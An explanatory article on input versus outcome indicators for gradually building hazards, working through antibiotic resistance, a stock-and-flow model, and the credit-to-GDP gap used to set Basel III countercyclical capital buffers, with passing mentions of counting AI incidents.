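# Input and outcome indicators for hazards that build up gradually

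## What is the difference between an input indicator and an outcome indicator?

An input indicator measures what drives a hazard, while an outcome indicator measures harm that has already occurred. The distinction matters most for hazards that build up gradually from additions that each look harmless, such as a loan, a course of antibiotics or a tonne of carbon dioxide. People monitoring such a hazard can count the additions or the damage, and the two counts may move in opposite directions in a given year. The same choice has come up with artificial intelligence, where a monitor could count the tasks that people hand over to AI agents or the accidents that follow.

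For antibiotic resistance, antibiotic consumption is an input indicator and the rate of resistant infections is an outcome indicator. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so heavier use tends to mean more resistance. The European Union publishes figures on both. Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues (2026), in *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030*, report that EU consumption fell by 6.9% in 2025, from 20.3 to 18.9 defined daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day. Over the same year, all three kinds of resistant bloodstream infection for which the EU has targets became more common. Infections with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) rose from 4.50 to 4.56 per 100,000 people. Those with *Escherichia coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, a widely used family of drugs, rose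 from 11.08 to 12.13, and those with *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems, which doctors reserve for severe cases, rose from 3.50 to 3.75.

The fall in antibiotic consumption makes 2025 look like a good year, but the infection figures make it look like a bad one. Both sets of figures are correct, and they don't prove that lower consumption has no effect. The infections of 2025 came from resistant strains that had spread over many years. Some of those strains reached patients through poor hospital hygiene rather than through a prescription, and hospitals differ in how often they take the blood samples that reveal infections. What each figure can show depends on whether it measures something closer to the cause or closer to the harm.

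### From the driver to the recorded harm

Most gradual hazards have four parts. A driver adds to a stock, the stock causes harm, and doctors, courts or agencies record some of that harm. For antibiotic resistance, the driver is prescribing, and the stock is the resistant bacteria in patients, hospitals and the wider population. The harm is the infections that the usual drugs no longer cure, and the recorded harm is those that reach a laboratory and then a national database.

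Environmental agencies use a longer version of this chain. *Environmental indicators* (Smeets and Weterings, 1999) describes the European Environment Agency's scheme, in which driving forces lead to pressures, pressures change the state of the environment, the changed state has impacts, and society responds. According to *Sustainability Indicators*, this scheme grew out of an older one that had only pressure, state and response. The number of cars in a city is a driving force, carbon dioxide emissions are a pressure, and the concentration of the gas in the air is a state. Emissions are a flow, measured as an amount per year, while the concentration is a stock, the amount that has built up so far. A measure of the stock falls in the middle of the chain, because it sums up all past inputs but does not yet measure harm. When Smeets and Weterings surveyed European countries' environmental reports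 in 1997, they found many figures on driving forces, pressures and states, but impact figures for only a few matters, such as forest damage and noise.

A change at one link in the chain does not always produce a matching change at the next. More driving need not mean more emissions if engines improve, and the same concentration of a pollutant may ruin one lake and leave another unharmed. Several drivers can also affect the same stock. Giske and colleagues distinguish careful prescribing, which reduces the advantage of resistant bacteria, from hospital hygiene and isolation, which keep those bacteria from passing between patients. A country could cut its prescribing and still see resistance rise because its hospitals neglected hygiene and isolation. For reasons like these, *Framing environmental indicators* criticises one-way chains as too simple and proposes causal networks instead. The chain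 is still a fair first sketch, as long as nobody mistakes one driver for the whole cause.

The last link, from harm to record, depends on testing and reporting. Giske and colleagues warn that EU-wide estimates can hide differences in how often hospitals take blood cultures and in how many hospitals report. If doctors tested 10% more patients with fever, recorded infections could rise by up to about 10% without any additional illness.

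Indicators at different points in the same causal chain can move in different directions. *Association between national action and trends in antibiotic resistance* (Jørgensen, Nguyen Thanh and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, compares national averages for 2000–2008 with those for 2008–2016. The condition of health systems, which it treats as the driver furthest upstream, worsened in only 6 of 73 countries. Antibiotic use rose in 55 of 65. Resistance rates rose in 16 of 32, which shows no overall trend. Far fewer countries have long data series on resistance than on use, so differences in the sample may explain part of the contrast. Even so, an analyst who used only one of these measures could have reported improvement, deterioration or stability, depending on the measure.

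### Position in the chain and timing

"Input" and "outcome" describe an indicator's place in the causal chain, while "leading" and "lagging" describe its timing relative to a particular harm. A leading indicator changes before the harm, and a lagging one changes with it or after it. People often use "input" and "leading" as synonyms, and likewise "outcome" and "lagging", which confuses causal position with timing. Calling a measure "leading" is incomplete without naming the harm.

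Timing terms such as "lead" come from the study of business cycles. In the late summer of 1937, as the United States slid into a steep recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, which statistics would best show when the slump was ending. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns answered in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1938). For each past recovery, they set a reference date, the month around which the upturns in production, employment, prices and other activities clustered, and counted how many months before or after it each statistical series had turned. Of 487 series, they kept 71 whose timing had been tolerably consistent. A lead in this original sense is the number of months by which a series turned before a named event, and it does not imply that the series caused the event.

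As a result, an outcome can be a leading indicator and an input can be a lagging one. In *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, Moore (1983) checked a list of 21 indicators that he had drawn up in 1950 against the business cycles of 1948 to 1975. His leading group included the liabilities of failed businesses, which are a harm that has already happened. His lagging group included consumer instalment debt, which is an input to later defaults. The list held up fairly well, and seven of the eight leading series, including business failures, still counted as leading at both the peaks and the troughs of the cycle in the 1970s.

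An indicator that lags one kind of event may lead another. Household debt trails the ordinary business cycle in Moore's list, but Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018), in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, find it unusually high in the run-up to banking crises. These findings don't conflict, because recessions and banking crises are different events. They also use different measures, the dollar value of instalment debt in one country and household credit relative to national income in many. Unemployment tends to turn before the economy does at a peak and after it at a trough, so it was dropped from the coincident indicators. Moore also found that at 39 of 41 turning points since 1885, the lagging group had turned before the leading group turned the opposite way. His explanation is that many lagging series, such as interest rates and inventories, are costs of production or affect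 them, and that rising costs discourage the new orders and building contracts that make up the leading group. Some of the intervals, including one of nearly seven years, were too long for this explanation to be convincing.

In industrial safety, "input" often has the reverse meaning. In the National Academies' *Assessment of Other Metrics Potentially Applicable to Chemical Agent Disposal Facilities*, input measures cover protective work, such as training and the design of safe equipment. A higher input therefore means a safer plant, whereas with credit, antibiotics or emissions it means a larger hazard. Safety specialists also disagree about which measures are leading indicators. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) found that a British regulator's guide classed failed alarm tests as both leading and lagging.

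### The stock equation

The arithmetic of a gradual hazard is short. Let S(t) be the stock at the start of year t, I(t) the amount that the driver adds during that year, and d the share of the stock that disappears each year through decay, repayment or removal. Then

S(t+1) = (1 − d) S(t) + I(t).

Suppose also that the harm in any year is proportional to the stock L years earlier:

H(t) = h × S(t − L),

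where h is the yearly harm per unit of stock. Real hazards are less regular than this. Harm may jump once the stock passes a threshold, and h may change as people adapt. The equations still capture the main difficulty, which is that harm arrives late.

Suppose a stock starts empty, the inflow is 100 in year 0 and grows by 10% a year, nothing leaves the stock (d = 0), and harm lags the stock by 10 years (L = 10). After 20 years the stock is 100 × (1.1²⁰ − 1) / 0.1, or about 5,730. The harm recorded in year 20 reflects the stock in year 10, which was about 1,590, or 28% of the year-20 stock. The gap is proportionally wider at the beginning. The first harm appears in year 11 and reflects a stock of 100, but the stock has reached about 1,850 by then.

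If the inflow stopped in year 20, yearly harm would still keep rising for a decade, to 3.6 times its year-20 level, because the stock that will cause it is already in place. Harm that past inputs will still cause even if the inputs stop today is called committed harm.

Suppose instead that the inflow is cut in half in year 20, to 336 rather than the expected 673, and stays there. The last two columns of the table give the stock ten years earlier, and each year's harm is proportional to that stock.

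| Year | Stock if the inflow keeps growing | Stock if the inflow halves | Stock behind the year's harm, growing inflow | Stock behind the year's harm, halved inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,730 | 5,730 | 1,590 | 1,590 |
| 25 | 9,830 | 7,410 | 3,180 | 3,180 |
| 30 | 16,450 | 9,090 | 5,730 | 5,730 |
| 35 | 27,100 | 10,770 | 9,830 | 7,410 |

The cut makes no difference to the harm until year 31. An official who had only the harm record would see harm more than triple in the decade after the reform and might well repeal the reform. If the official had only the inflow figures, the fall by half could suggest that the hazard was shrinking, even though the stock grows by another 59% over those ten years.

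With an annual removal rate of d = 0.1, the stock in year 20 would be only about 3,300 and would lose about 330 units a year. The halved inflow of 336 would barely exceed this loss, so the stock would stay almost level. The stock falls only when the inflow is below d × S, so when d is close to zero, reducing the inflow merely slows the growth.

The growth rate matters as much as the delay. When the inflow has grown at a steady annual rate g for a long time, the stock that caused current harm approaches a fraction (1 + g)^(−L) of the present stock, where L is the delay in years. With a ten-year delay, this fraction is 74% at 3% annual growth, 39% at 10%, and 16% at 20%. For a given delay, outcome indicators are therefore least informative about the hazards that grow fastest.

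### Counts and rates

A count of inputs or harms is hard to interpret without a denominator. Total harm equals exposure multiplied by harm per exposure, where exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven. Suppose a haulage firm has 100 accidents over 100 million miles in one year and 120 accidents over 200 million miles in the next. Accidents have risen by 20%, but accidents per million miles have fallen from 1.0 to 0.6. Without the mileage, nobody could tell whether the drivers had become worse or the firm had become busier. Similarly, a count of AI incidents is hard to interpret without the number of conversations held or actions taken. The National Academies therefore advise safety managers to use rates rather than absolute numbers.

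The EU divides both antibiotic doses and resistant infections by population so that countries of different sizes, such as Malta and Germany, can be compared. But population is a poor guide to how many patients needed antibiotics, and Giske and colleagues point out that the EU has no measure of whether prescriptions were appropriate. Doses per inhabitant could fall as much after a winter with little influenza as after a real improvement in prescribing.

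Smeets and Weterings recommend efficiency indicators, such as energy per passenger mile or emissions per unit of national income, for judging whether a society is becoming more efficient. These rates can't replace a measure of total emissions, because the stock of gas in the air depends on the total. If emissions per unit of output fall by 2% a year while output grows by 3%, total emissions still rise by about 1%.

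A rate must also be based on enough events to be useful. Hopkins gives the example of a single industrial site that goes many years without a death. Its fatality rate doesn't show how well the site is managed, whereas the rate for the whole industry may be quite informative.

### When a warning is usable

An accurate indicator may still help no one. A warning is usable only if its lead time is longer than people need to notice, decide and act, the signal is reliable enough, and someone can act on it.

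Acting on a warning usually takes longer than it seems. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), which uses EWIs to mean early warning indicators, describes three delays. Statistics come out late, officials watch a trend for a while before responding, and the international Basel III rules then give banks a year to build up the extra capital a regulator demands. If the figures arrive one quarter late and officials watch for two more quarters, 21 months pass before the capital is in place. Drehmann and Juselius want a signal at least one and a half to two years ahead. Aldasoro and colleagues remark that, strictly speaking, the final year before a crisis could be disregarded because it is by then too late for major preventive action.

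More lead time isn't always better. Drehmann and Juselius set an upper limit of five years. They argue that booms are popular, so a regulator who acts very early will face years of criticism before events confirm the warning, if they ever do. They also want signals to persist, since officials are unlikely to act on an indicator that switches its warning on and off from one quarter to the next.

An indicator can be unreliable because it misses harms or because it raises false alarms, and a false alarm can be defined only over a fixed period. *What do EWIs tell us?*, from the Bank for International Settlements, counts a signal as a false alarm if no crisis follows within three years. Aldasoro and colleagues show the trade-off between the two errors with British data on the credit gap, the amount by which the ratio of credit to national income exceeds its long-run trend. An alarm threshold of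 9 percentage points catches the crises of 1991 and 2007 but also produces some false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but above 11.5 points it also misses the 2007 crisis. Two crises in one country are little evidence for choosing a threshold, a typical difficulty with rare harms.

How reliable is reliable enough depends on what action costs. Drehmann and Juselius assign a cost to a crisis, a cost to regulation, and a share of the crisis damage that regulation prevents. A simple rule follows from their set-up. Acting on a signal pays when

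q × φ × C > R,

where q is the chance that harm really follows the signal, φ the share of the harm that action prevents, C the cost of the harm and R the cost of acting. If the harm costs 20 times as much as the precaution and the precaution prevents half of it, acting pays whenever q exceeds one in ten. Nine false alarms for every correct one would be the break-even point. A very costly precaution needs a much better signal. Drehmann and Juselius add that policymakers seldom know these costs, which is why they judge their indicators over every possible threshold instead of at a single one.

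Combining indicators can help. Mitchell and Burns looked for a series that led every recovery by the same interval and showed no erratic movements, but found none. They thought it unsafe to judge current conditions from only one or a few series, and regarded even their full list as an aid to judgment, not a mechanical method of forecasting.

The requirement that someone can act on an indicator covers motive as well as authority. Hopkins recounts that at BP's refinery in Texas City, the number of incidents in which the plant's contents escaped, such as spills, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. An explosion followed in March 2005. The company had these figures, and the managers had the authority to spend money on the plant. But their bonuses depended mostly on costs and financial results, and the safety part rewarded low rates of personal injury, not fewer leaks.

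## Does credit growth warn of banking crises before loan defaults do?

Credit usually grows faster than normal for several years before a banking crisis, while loan defaults climb only when the crisis is near or has begun. New lending drives the hazard by adding to the stock of debt that households and firms owe, and defaults are the first harm that banks record. Credit growth, the input indicator, therefore gives the earlier warning, but at the error rates researchers have measured, about two in three of its warnings are false alarms. Regulators still use it when they decide how much capital banks must hold.

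### Why defaults rise late

A non-performing loan is one on which the borrower has stopped paying, usually for at least 90 days. The share of such loans can be a misleading measure of a bank's health because it tends to fall during a boom. Borrowers in difficulty can refinance, or sell a house for more than they paid. New lending also increases the total before the new loans have had time to go bad. If a bank's total loans grow from £100 billion to £120 billion in a year while its non-performing loans grow from £2 billion to £2.2 billion, bad loans have risen by 10%, but their share has fallen from 2.0% to 1.8%.

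The Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors that writes the Basel III rules, considered bank losses as a possible trigger for raising banks' capital requirements and found them unsuitable. Its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains that losses are low throughout good times, so low losses can't distinguish a mild expansion from a dangerous one. A rule that raised capital whenever losses were low would require very large buffers early in every upswing. Bank profits did little better, giving a good signal in the United States and Britain before 2007 and in Spain in the early 1990s, but a poor one in other cases. In the United States in the early 1990s, total pre-tax profits rose through the period of stress even as loan write-offs surged.

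### How the credit-to-GDP gap is built

The Committee instead chose the credit-to-GDP gap, which Borio and Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements had proposed in 2002. It compares the debt of households and non-financial firms, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. This ratio drifts upward for decades as financial systems develop, so a high level alone is weak evidence of risk. Because the gap measures accumulated debt rather than yearly lending, it changes little after one year of fast lending but a great deal after five in a row.

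The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics. Given a series y, the filter finds the trend τ that minimises

Σ (y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ [(τ_{t+1} − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_{t−1})]².

The first sum penalises the trend for differing from the data, and the second penalises it for changing slope. The number λ sets the balance between them. The trend matches the data exactly when λ is zero and is almost a straight line when λ is very high. Economists normally use 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles. The Basel Committee uses 400,000 because credit cycles last much longer. Under the common rule that λ rises with the fourth power of cycle length, that value suits cycles about four times as long as the business cycle, since 1,600 × 4⁴ is 409,600.

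The filter is also one-sided. Each quarter, the statistician refits the trend using only the data up to that quarter and keeps only its final point. This imitates the position of an official who can't know what credit will do next year.

In the Committee's example for Britain, credit was £1,929.5 billion and annual GDP was £1,343.9 billion in the first quarter of 2007, a ratio of 143.6%. The trend was 133.3%, so the gap was 10.3 percentage points.

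### From the gap to a capital buffer

Bank capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Basel III allows national authorities to require extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, when credit grows too fast, and to release it when banks come under stress. The buffer is mainly meant to let banks keep lending through the bust, and any slowing of the boom is a welcome side effect.

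The guide for setting the buffer has two trigger levels. For a gap G in percentage points, the buffer as a share of risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier loans count for more) is

- 0 if G is 2 or less,
- 2.5% × (G − 2) / 8 if G is between 2 and 10,
- 2.5% if G is 10 or more.

A gap of 6 therefore implies a buffer of 1.25%. The Committee wanted the lower level to be low enough for the guide to switch on two to three years before a crisis, yet high enough to stay off in normal times. It wanted the upper level to be low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis. Applied to Britain, where the crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, the formula gives these values:

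| Quarter | Gap (percentage points) | Buffer under the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 Q4 | −0.2 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q4 | 4.9 | 0.9% |
| 2006 Q2 | 9.7 | 2.4% |
| 2007 Q3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap first passed 2 exactly three years before the crisis, but the delay in publishing statistics and the year that banks get to comply use up 15 months of that time. If British officials had followed the guide at once, the buffer in force when the crisis began would have been 2.4%, based on the gap in mid-2006. If they had waited two more quarters before each decision, the buffer would have been based on the gap in late 2005 and would have been only 0.9%, less than half as large.

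### How well the gap has predicted crises

In its 2010 guidance, the Basel Committee computed the gap for 24 past banking crises and sorted the crises by severity and origin. The table gives the average gap at three points in time relative to the crisis.

| Kind of crisis | Fifth year before | Third year before | Last year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine very severe crises | 10.7 | 16.0 | 17.1 |
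| Nine other domestic crises | 2.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Six crises that came from abroad | −5.1 | −1.9 | 2.7 |

The severe crises followed large and early gaps, although Ireland's gap of 53 points raises the last figure (the other eight average about 12.5). The gap measures domestic lending, so it can't detect a danger that builds up in another country. German banks lost money in 2007 mainly on assets in the United States and Ireland, and Germany's gap averaged −11 in the year before. The Committee chose its levels of 2 and 10 after looking at these same crises, which partly explains the good fit.

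Drehmann (2013), in *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, ran a larger test on 39 economies and 33 crises, with data starting in 1970 at the earliest. A signal is on in any quarter when the gap exceeds a threshold, and it is correct if a crisis begins within three years. The hit rate is the share of crises with at least one correct signal in the three years before they began. The false alarm rate is the share of normal quarters in which the signal was on. Drehmann reports a "noise-to-signal ratio", which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. The last column gives the false alarm rate, calculated by multiplying that ratio by the hit rate.

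| Gap threshold | Hit rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 48% | 44% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | 35% |
| 6 | 82% | 33% | 27% |
| 8 | 79% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 70% | 22% | 15% |

These figures cover credit from all lenders. When Drehmann counted only credit from domestic banks, the hit rate at a threshold of 10 fell to 48%. In the United States, banks supplied as little as 30% of total credit in 2013. An input indicator that covers only part of the driver can miss growth in the rest, such as loans that banks had packaged and sold to investors.

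Any single threshold trades one of the two errors against the other, so researchers compare indicators across all thresholds using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC is the chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen quarter from the run-up to a crisis than in one from normal times. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

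Aldasoro and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each of the twelve quarters before a crisis, using data from up to 42 economies. Besides the gap, they tested the debt service ratio (the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments) and how far house prices were from their trend.

| Quarters before the crisis | Credit-to-GDP gap | Debt service ratio | House price gap |
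|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The credit gap predicts banking crises about equally well at every lead time, which suits regulators who need years to act. House prices are informative two years before a crisis but uninformative in the final year, because they have often begun to fall by then. An official who watched only house prices might mistake that fall for a welcome correction.

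The evidence is thinner than it looks because the data cover many countries but few crises. Aldasoro and colleagues test the credit gap on 30 crises, excluding those that came from abroad. When they compare all their main indicators on the same data, they have 19 crises, 12 of them from the global crisis of 2007–09. Older data offer some support. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a 2012 article by Schularick and Taylor, who studied credit booms from 1870 to 2008, as evidence that measures of this kind have had predictive power since at least the 1870s.

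### The debt service ratio

The debt service ratio, the share of income spent on debt payments, comes between the stock of debt and defaults in the causal chain. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Do debt service costs affect macroeconomic and financial stability?*, give the example of a borrower who earns 2,500 Swiss francs a month and takes out a 20-year mortgage of 150,000 francs. At an interest rate of 2%, the monthly payments are about 760 francs, or 30% of income. At 5%, they are about 990 francs, or 40%. The debt is five times annual income in both cases, so a measure of debt alone would not show that the borrower is closer to default at the higher rate.

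The debt service ratio is most precise shortly before a crisis because interest rates can move fast. In the 27 countries that Drehmann and Juselius studied, a debt service ratio more than 6 points above its 15-year average preceded 68% of crises. Its noise-to-signal ratio was only 5%, against 17% for the best threshold of the credit gap. Nearly all of that precision came from the final year before a crisis, too late for a new capital requirement to help. Three years ahead, the debt service ratio's best noise-to-signal ratio was 33%, compared with 26% for the credit gap.

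Later results have been weaker. Aldasoro and colleagues studied 28 crises and used a slightly different average. The debt service ratio still signalled 68% of the crises, but its noise-to-signal ratio rose to 22%. In the 2012 draft of their paper on early warning indicators, Drehmann and Juselius described the AUROC of both measures as very close to 1, but it is about 0.8 in the later study. Early results from a few dozen crises probably overstate how well an indicator will predict new ones.

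### What a signal means when crises are rare

A hit rate of 80% does not mean that a signal is right 80% of the time. Suppose that a crisis follows within three years in 10% of country-years, that the hit rate is 80% and that the false alarm rate is 20%, close to Drehmann's result for a threshold of 8. In 1,000 country-years, 100 precede a crisis and 900 don't. The signal is on in 80 of the 100 and in 180 of the 900, or 260 in all. It is right in 80 of those 260, about 31%. In general,

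q = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the base rate (the share of country-years that precede a crisis), h the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and q the chance that a signal is right.

The estimated chance of a crisis rises from 10% to 31% when the signal is on and falls to 2.7% (20 in 740) when it is off. Most signals are still false because normal years are much more common than crisis years. If the base rate of crises were 5%, the same signal would be right 17% of the time, and if it were 20%, half of the time.

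A base rate of 10% is reasonable. Drehmann's 33 crises have at most 99 pre-crisis years in total, and if each of his 39 economies had 30 years of data, those years would make up about 8% of the data. The 31% chance of a crisis after a signal is, if anything, too high. A crisis counts as a hit if the signal was on at any time in the three years before it, so the signal may have been off in many of those quarters. If it were on in only 60% of them, the chance would be 25%.

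Aldasoro and colleagues put the figure at around 50% as a rule of thumb, and warn that it depends heavily on the sample. Both estimates can be reasonable. If a signal stays on for the five years before a crisis, counting by quarter with a three-year limit treats its first two years as false alarms, while counting the whole episode once treats it as correct. Combining indicators also helps. Aldasoro and colleagues caught 69% of crises, with a false alarm rate of about 8%, by requiring both a high household debt service ratio and a recent house price boom. At a 10% base rate, such a signal would be right nearly half the time, though few countries have the data.

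### When it pays to act on a doubtful signal

A signal that is wrong two times in three can still be worth acting on. The set-up of Drehmann and Juselius implies that acting is worthwhile when q exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids. At q = 31%, a buffer is worth imposing if it costs less than 31% of the loss it would prevent. If it costs more, the authority should ignore the signal. If it costs less than 2.7% of the loss, the authority should require the buffer even when the signal is off, because the risk in quiet years is high enough to justify it. The signal changes the decision only when the cost is between those two values.

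The same reasoning applies to choosing the threshold. Suppose the loss avoided is ten times the cost of the buffer. In the same 1,000 country-years, lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 catches 9 more of the 100 pre-crisis years, each with a net benefit of 9 units of cost, and adds 46 false alarms that cost 1 unit each. The gain of 81 exceeds the added cost of 46, so the change is worthwhile. Lowering the threshold again from 8 to 6 is not, because the gain is 27 and the added cost is 59. If the loss avoided were thirty times the cost, every reduction down to 2 would be worthwhile. The sliding scale from 2 to 10 can be read as a compromise between authorities with different views of that ratio.

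Drehmann and Juselius cite a simulation by Drehmann that used a range of realistic assumptions about costs and benefits. Under some of them, a sensible authority would care almost only about missed crises, and under others almost only about false alarms. Many researchers therefore choose, by convention, the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of crises.

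### Criticisms of the gap

In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014), Drehmann and Tsatsaronis sort objections to the gap into three groups: whether it suits the purpose of the buffer, how well it predicts crises, especially in emerging economies, and how reliably it can be measured. They accept that many have merit, but reply that some rest on a misunderstanding of the buffer's purpose or the indicator's role, and that the gap has been a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

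The best-known objection about measurement is Edge and Meisenzahl's 2011 argument that the gap is unreliable in real time. A gap can change after publication because statisticians correct the figures for credit and GDP, or because later data alter the estimated trend. Drehmann cites their finding that corrections to American data hardly change the gap, so revisions come mainly from the trend. When credit has been rising quickly, a one-sided filter has no later data to show whether the rise will last, and an estimate made five years later may give a quite different gap for the same quarter.

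This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how far credit was above a sustainable level. It matters less for prediction, because the hit rates above come from one-sided gaps and so already reflect errors in the estimated trend. To be useful for prediction, the gap only needs to have been high before crises and low at other times.

Using the Hodrick-Prescott filter or not seems to make little difference to crisis prediction, although Hamilton objected to the filter in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018). Kalatie, Laakkonen and Tölö (2015), in *Indicators used in setting the countercyclical capital buffer*, tested some 50 indicators on the 28 countries then in the EU, with data from 1970 to 2012. The filtered gap, the three-year change in the credit ratio and the ratio's deviation from its five-year average performed equally well. Ratios of credit to GDP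 did much better than credit growth on its own, and the evidence for indicators from banks' balance sheets was weaker. The dating of crises affected the results more than the choice of filter did, since many indicators scored consistently better or worse when Kalatie and colleagues switched to another list of crises.

The filter does cause problems after a bust. The trend rises with the credit ratio during a boom but declines only slowly when borrowers pay down their debts, so the ratio can stay below it for a decade. In June 2017, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, the gap was −17.7 percentage points in Britain and −50.7 in Spain. If Spain's trend had stayed constant, credit would have had to grow by more than 52% of GDP to reach the Basel guide's threshold for a buffer.

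Britain's credit-to-GDP gap was negative in every quarter from early 1999 to the end of 2003, although the credit ratio rose from 103% to 120% of GDP. In early 2002 the ratio was 11.5 points higher than three years before, but the gap was −1.7. An indicator based on the ratio's three-year change would have given a warning then, more than five years before the crisis. A test that requires a crisis within three years would count that warning as false, so the verdict on an indicator can depend heavily on the time limit.

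The credit-to-GDP ratio can also mislead when GDP falls, because it rises even if nobody borrows more. The Basel Committee advises authorities not to follow the guide in that case.

Some booms end without a crisis. Germany had a large credit gap around the turn of the century, and by the formal test every signal was a false alarm. Yet German banks came under severe strain in the early 2000s, and Drehmann argues that an extra buffer would have been worth having. This is reasonable because a buffer is meant to cover losses even when no crisis follows. But counting strain as a success makes the indicator harder to refute, since most large booms leave some strain behind. The forecasts made in 2018 offer a cleaner test. Using data for June 2017, Aldasoro and colleagues found red signals from the credit gap in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Switzerland. None had a systemic banking crisis in the next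 three years.

Finally, an indicator that predicts crises may be a poor guide to the size of the losses. In *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, an International Monetary Fund study of EU countries, Wezel (2019) found that the gap is not always the best indicator when the aim is to cover banks' loan losses.

### Forecasting the gap

Recent research has tried to get earlier warnings by forecasting credit. Boum Galiana and Bouvatier (2025), in *Forecast-based credit-to-GDP gaps for macroprudential policy*, propose two additional measures. One is a gap calculated from forecasts as well as past data, which some supervisors had already considered, and the other is a new measure that predicts the gap itself. Both use singular spectrum analysis, which separates a series into trend, cycles and noise. The measures help to predict the early stages of a credit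 boom, but their accuracy differs between countries and depends on conditions in the credit market.

British officials in 2006 would have needed to decide more than a year ahead, and a forecast of the gap would have helped by showing them the boom earlier. But just as many booms would end harmlessly, and the forecast would add its own errors to those of the gap. A supervisor who acted on it would therefore get more false alarms in return for more lead time.

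### A buffer before any signal

Some authorities require a countercyclical buffer even in ordinary times, when credit shows no sign of excess. Supervisors call this a positive neutral buffer. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) permits it without requiring it, and gives two reasons for it. First, banks then have capital that authorities can release after a sudden shock, including one unrelated to credit. Second, banks may be more willing to use a buffer in hard times once the authority has formally released it. Researchers are still studying how large the neutral rate should be. In 2025 the European Central Bank published two working papers on the question for the euro area, *From losses to buffer* and *From risk to buffer*.

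Neither reason depends on the gap being a bad predictor of credit-driven crises, but the change does show that these authorities no longer consider a low gap enough reason to set no buffer. In the example above, when there is no signal, no crisis follows 97% of the time. But if a crisis does enough damage, the remaining 2.7% risk justifies a small buffer, and shocks from abroad or from outside the financial system add to that risk. Germany had a gap of −11 in 2007, so it would have entered the crisis with no countercyclical buffer under the guide, but with one under a neutral rate.

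How much the authorities trust a high gap is harder to judge. They can still raise the buffer above the neutral rate when credit grows too fast, and the Basel Committee still expects them to calculate and publish the gap. But the Committee also says that the gap need not dominate their decisions and does not always work well in every country. The 2010 guidance contained the same warning, so official confidence was limited from the start. The neutral buffer reduces the harm when the indicator fails or gives a late signal, and the gap informs only the amount added above the neutral rate.

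It also makes the decision to release the buffer more important, and the gap is of little help in making that decision. Britain's gap went on rising after the crisis began, to 23.8 in early 2009, because credit was still growing while GDP shrank. An authority that followed the gap mechanically would have kept the buffer at its maximum through the worst of the crisis. For deciding when to release the buffer, the Basel Committee points to market signs of stress and banks' published results, so that the buffer can shrink as losses use up banks' capital. Loan losses are among the better guides to when banks need the buffer, though they are a poor basis for building it up.

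## Does antibiotic consumption warn of resistant infections?

Within a single hospital, resistance often rises after heavier use of an antibiotic, usually a few months later. A country's total consumption, however, is a poor predictor of resistant infections over the next few years. Between 2019 and 2025, EU consumption fell by 5%, yet two of the three kinds of resistant infection with EU targets became more common. Antibiotic use is a main cause of resistance, but resistant bacteria also spread between people who have taken no antibiotic, and they can persist for years after doctors stop prescribing a drug.

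### How antibiotic use selects resistant bacteria

Among the billions of bacteria in a person's gut, a few may survive an antibiotic because of a chance mutation or a gene picked up from other bacteria. Without the drug they have no advantage, and often grow slightly more slowly. A course of antibiotics kills their vulnerable competitors throughout the body, not only at the site of the infection, and the survivors multiply. The patient may feel well and carry them for months, passing them on by touch or through shared equipment. The harm comes later, when these bacteria get into a carrier's urine or blood and the usual drug fails.

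Genes for resistance to different antibiotics often sit together on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy to one another. Using one antibiotic can therefore also select for resistance to others.

A simple model relates use to resistance over time. Let r be the number of people carrying a resistant strain of some species divided by the number carrying a vulnerable one. Each month a share u of carriers take the drug, which clears a vulnerable strain with probability k and leaves a resistant one alone. Resistant strains also lose a share c each month because they grow more slowly. Then

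r(next month) = r × (1 − c) / (1 − u × k).

Resistance spreads when u × k is greater than c, so the threshold of use is u = c / k. If c is 1% and k is 50%, the threshold is 2% of carriers taking the drug each month. If 4% take it, a resistant share of 10% grows to 27% in ten years. If use then falls by half, the share stays at 27%. If use stops completely, the share takes another ten years to return to 10%, or about a century if c is only 0.1%. The model omits hygiene and strains arriving from abroad, but it shows why a large cut in use can have no visible effect on resistance.

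### What health agencies measure

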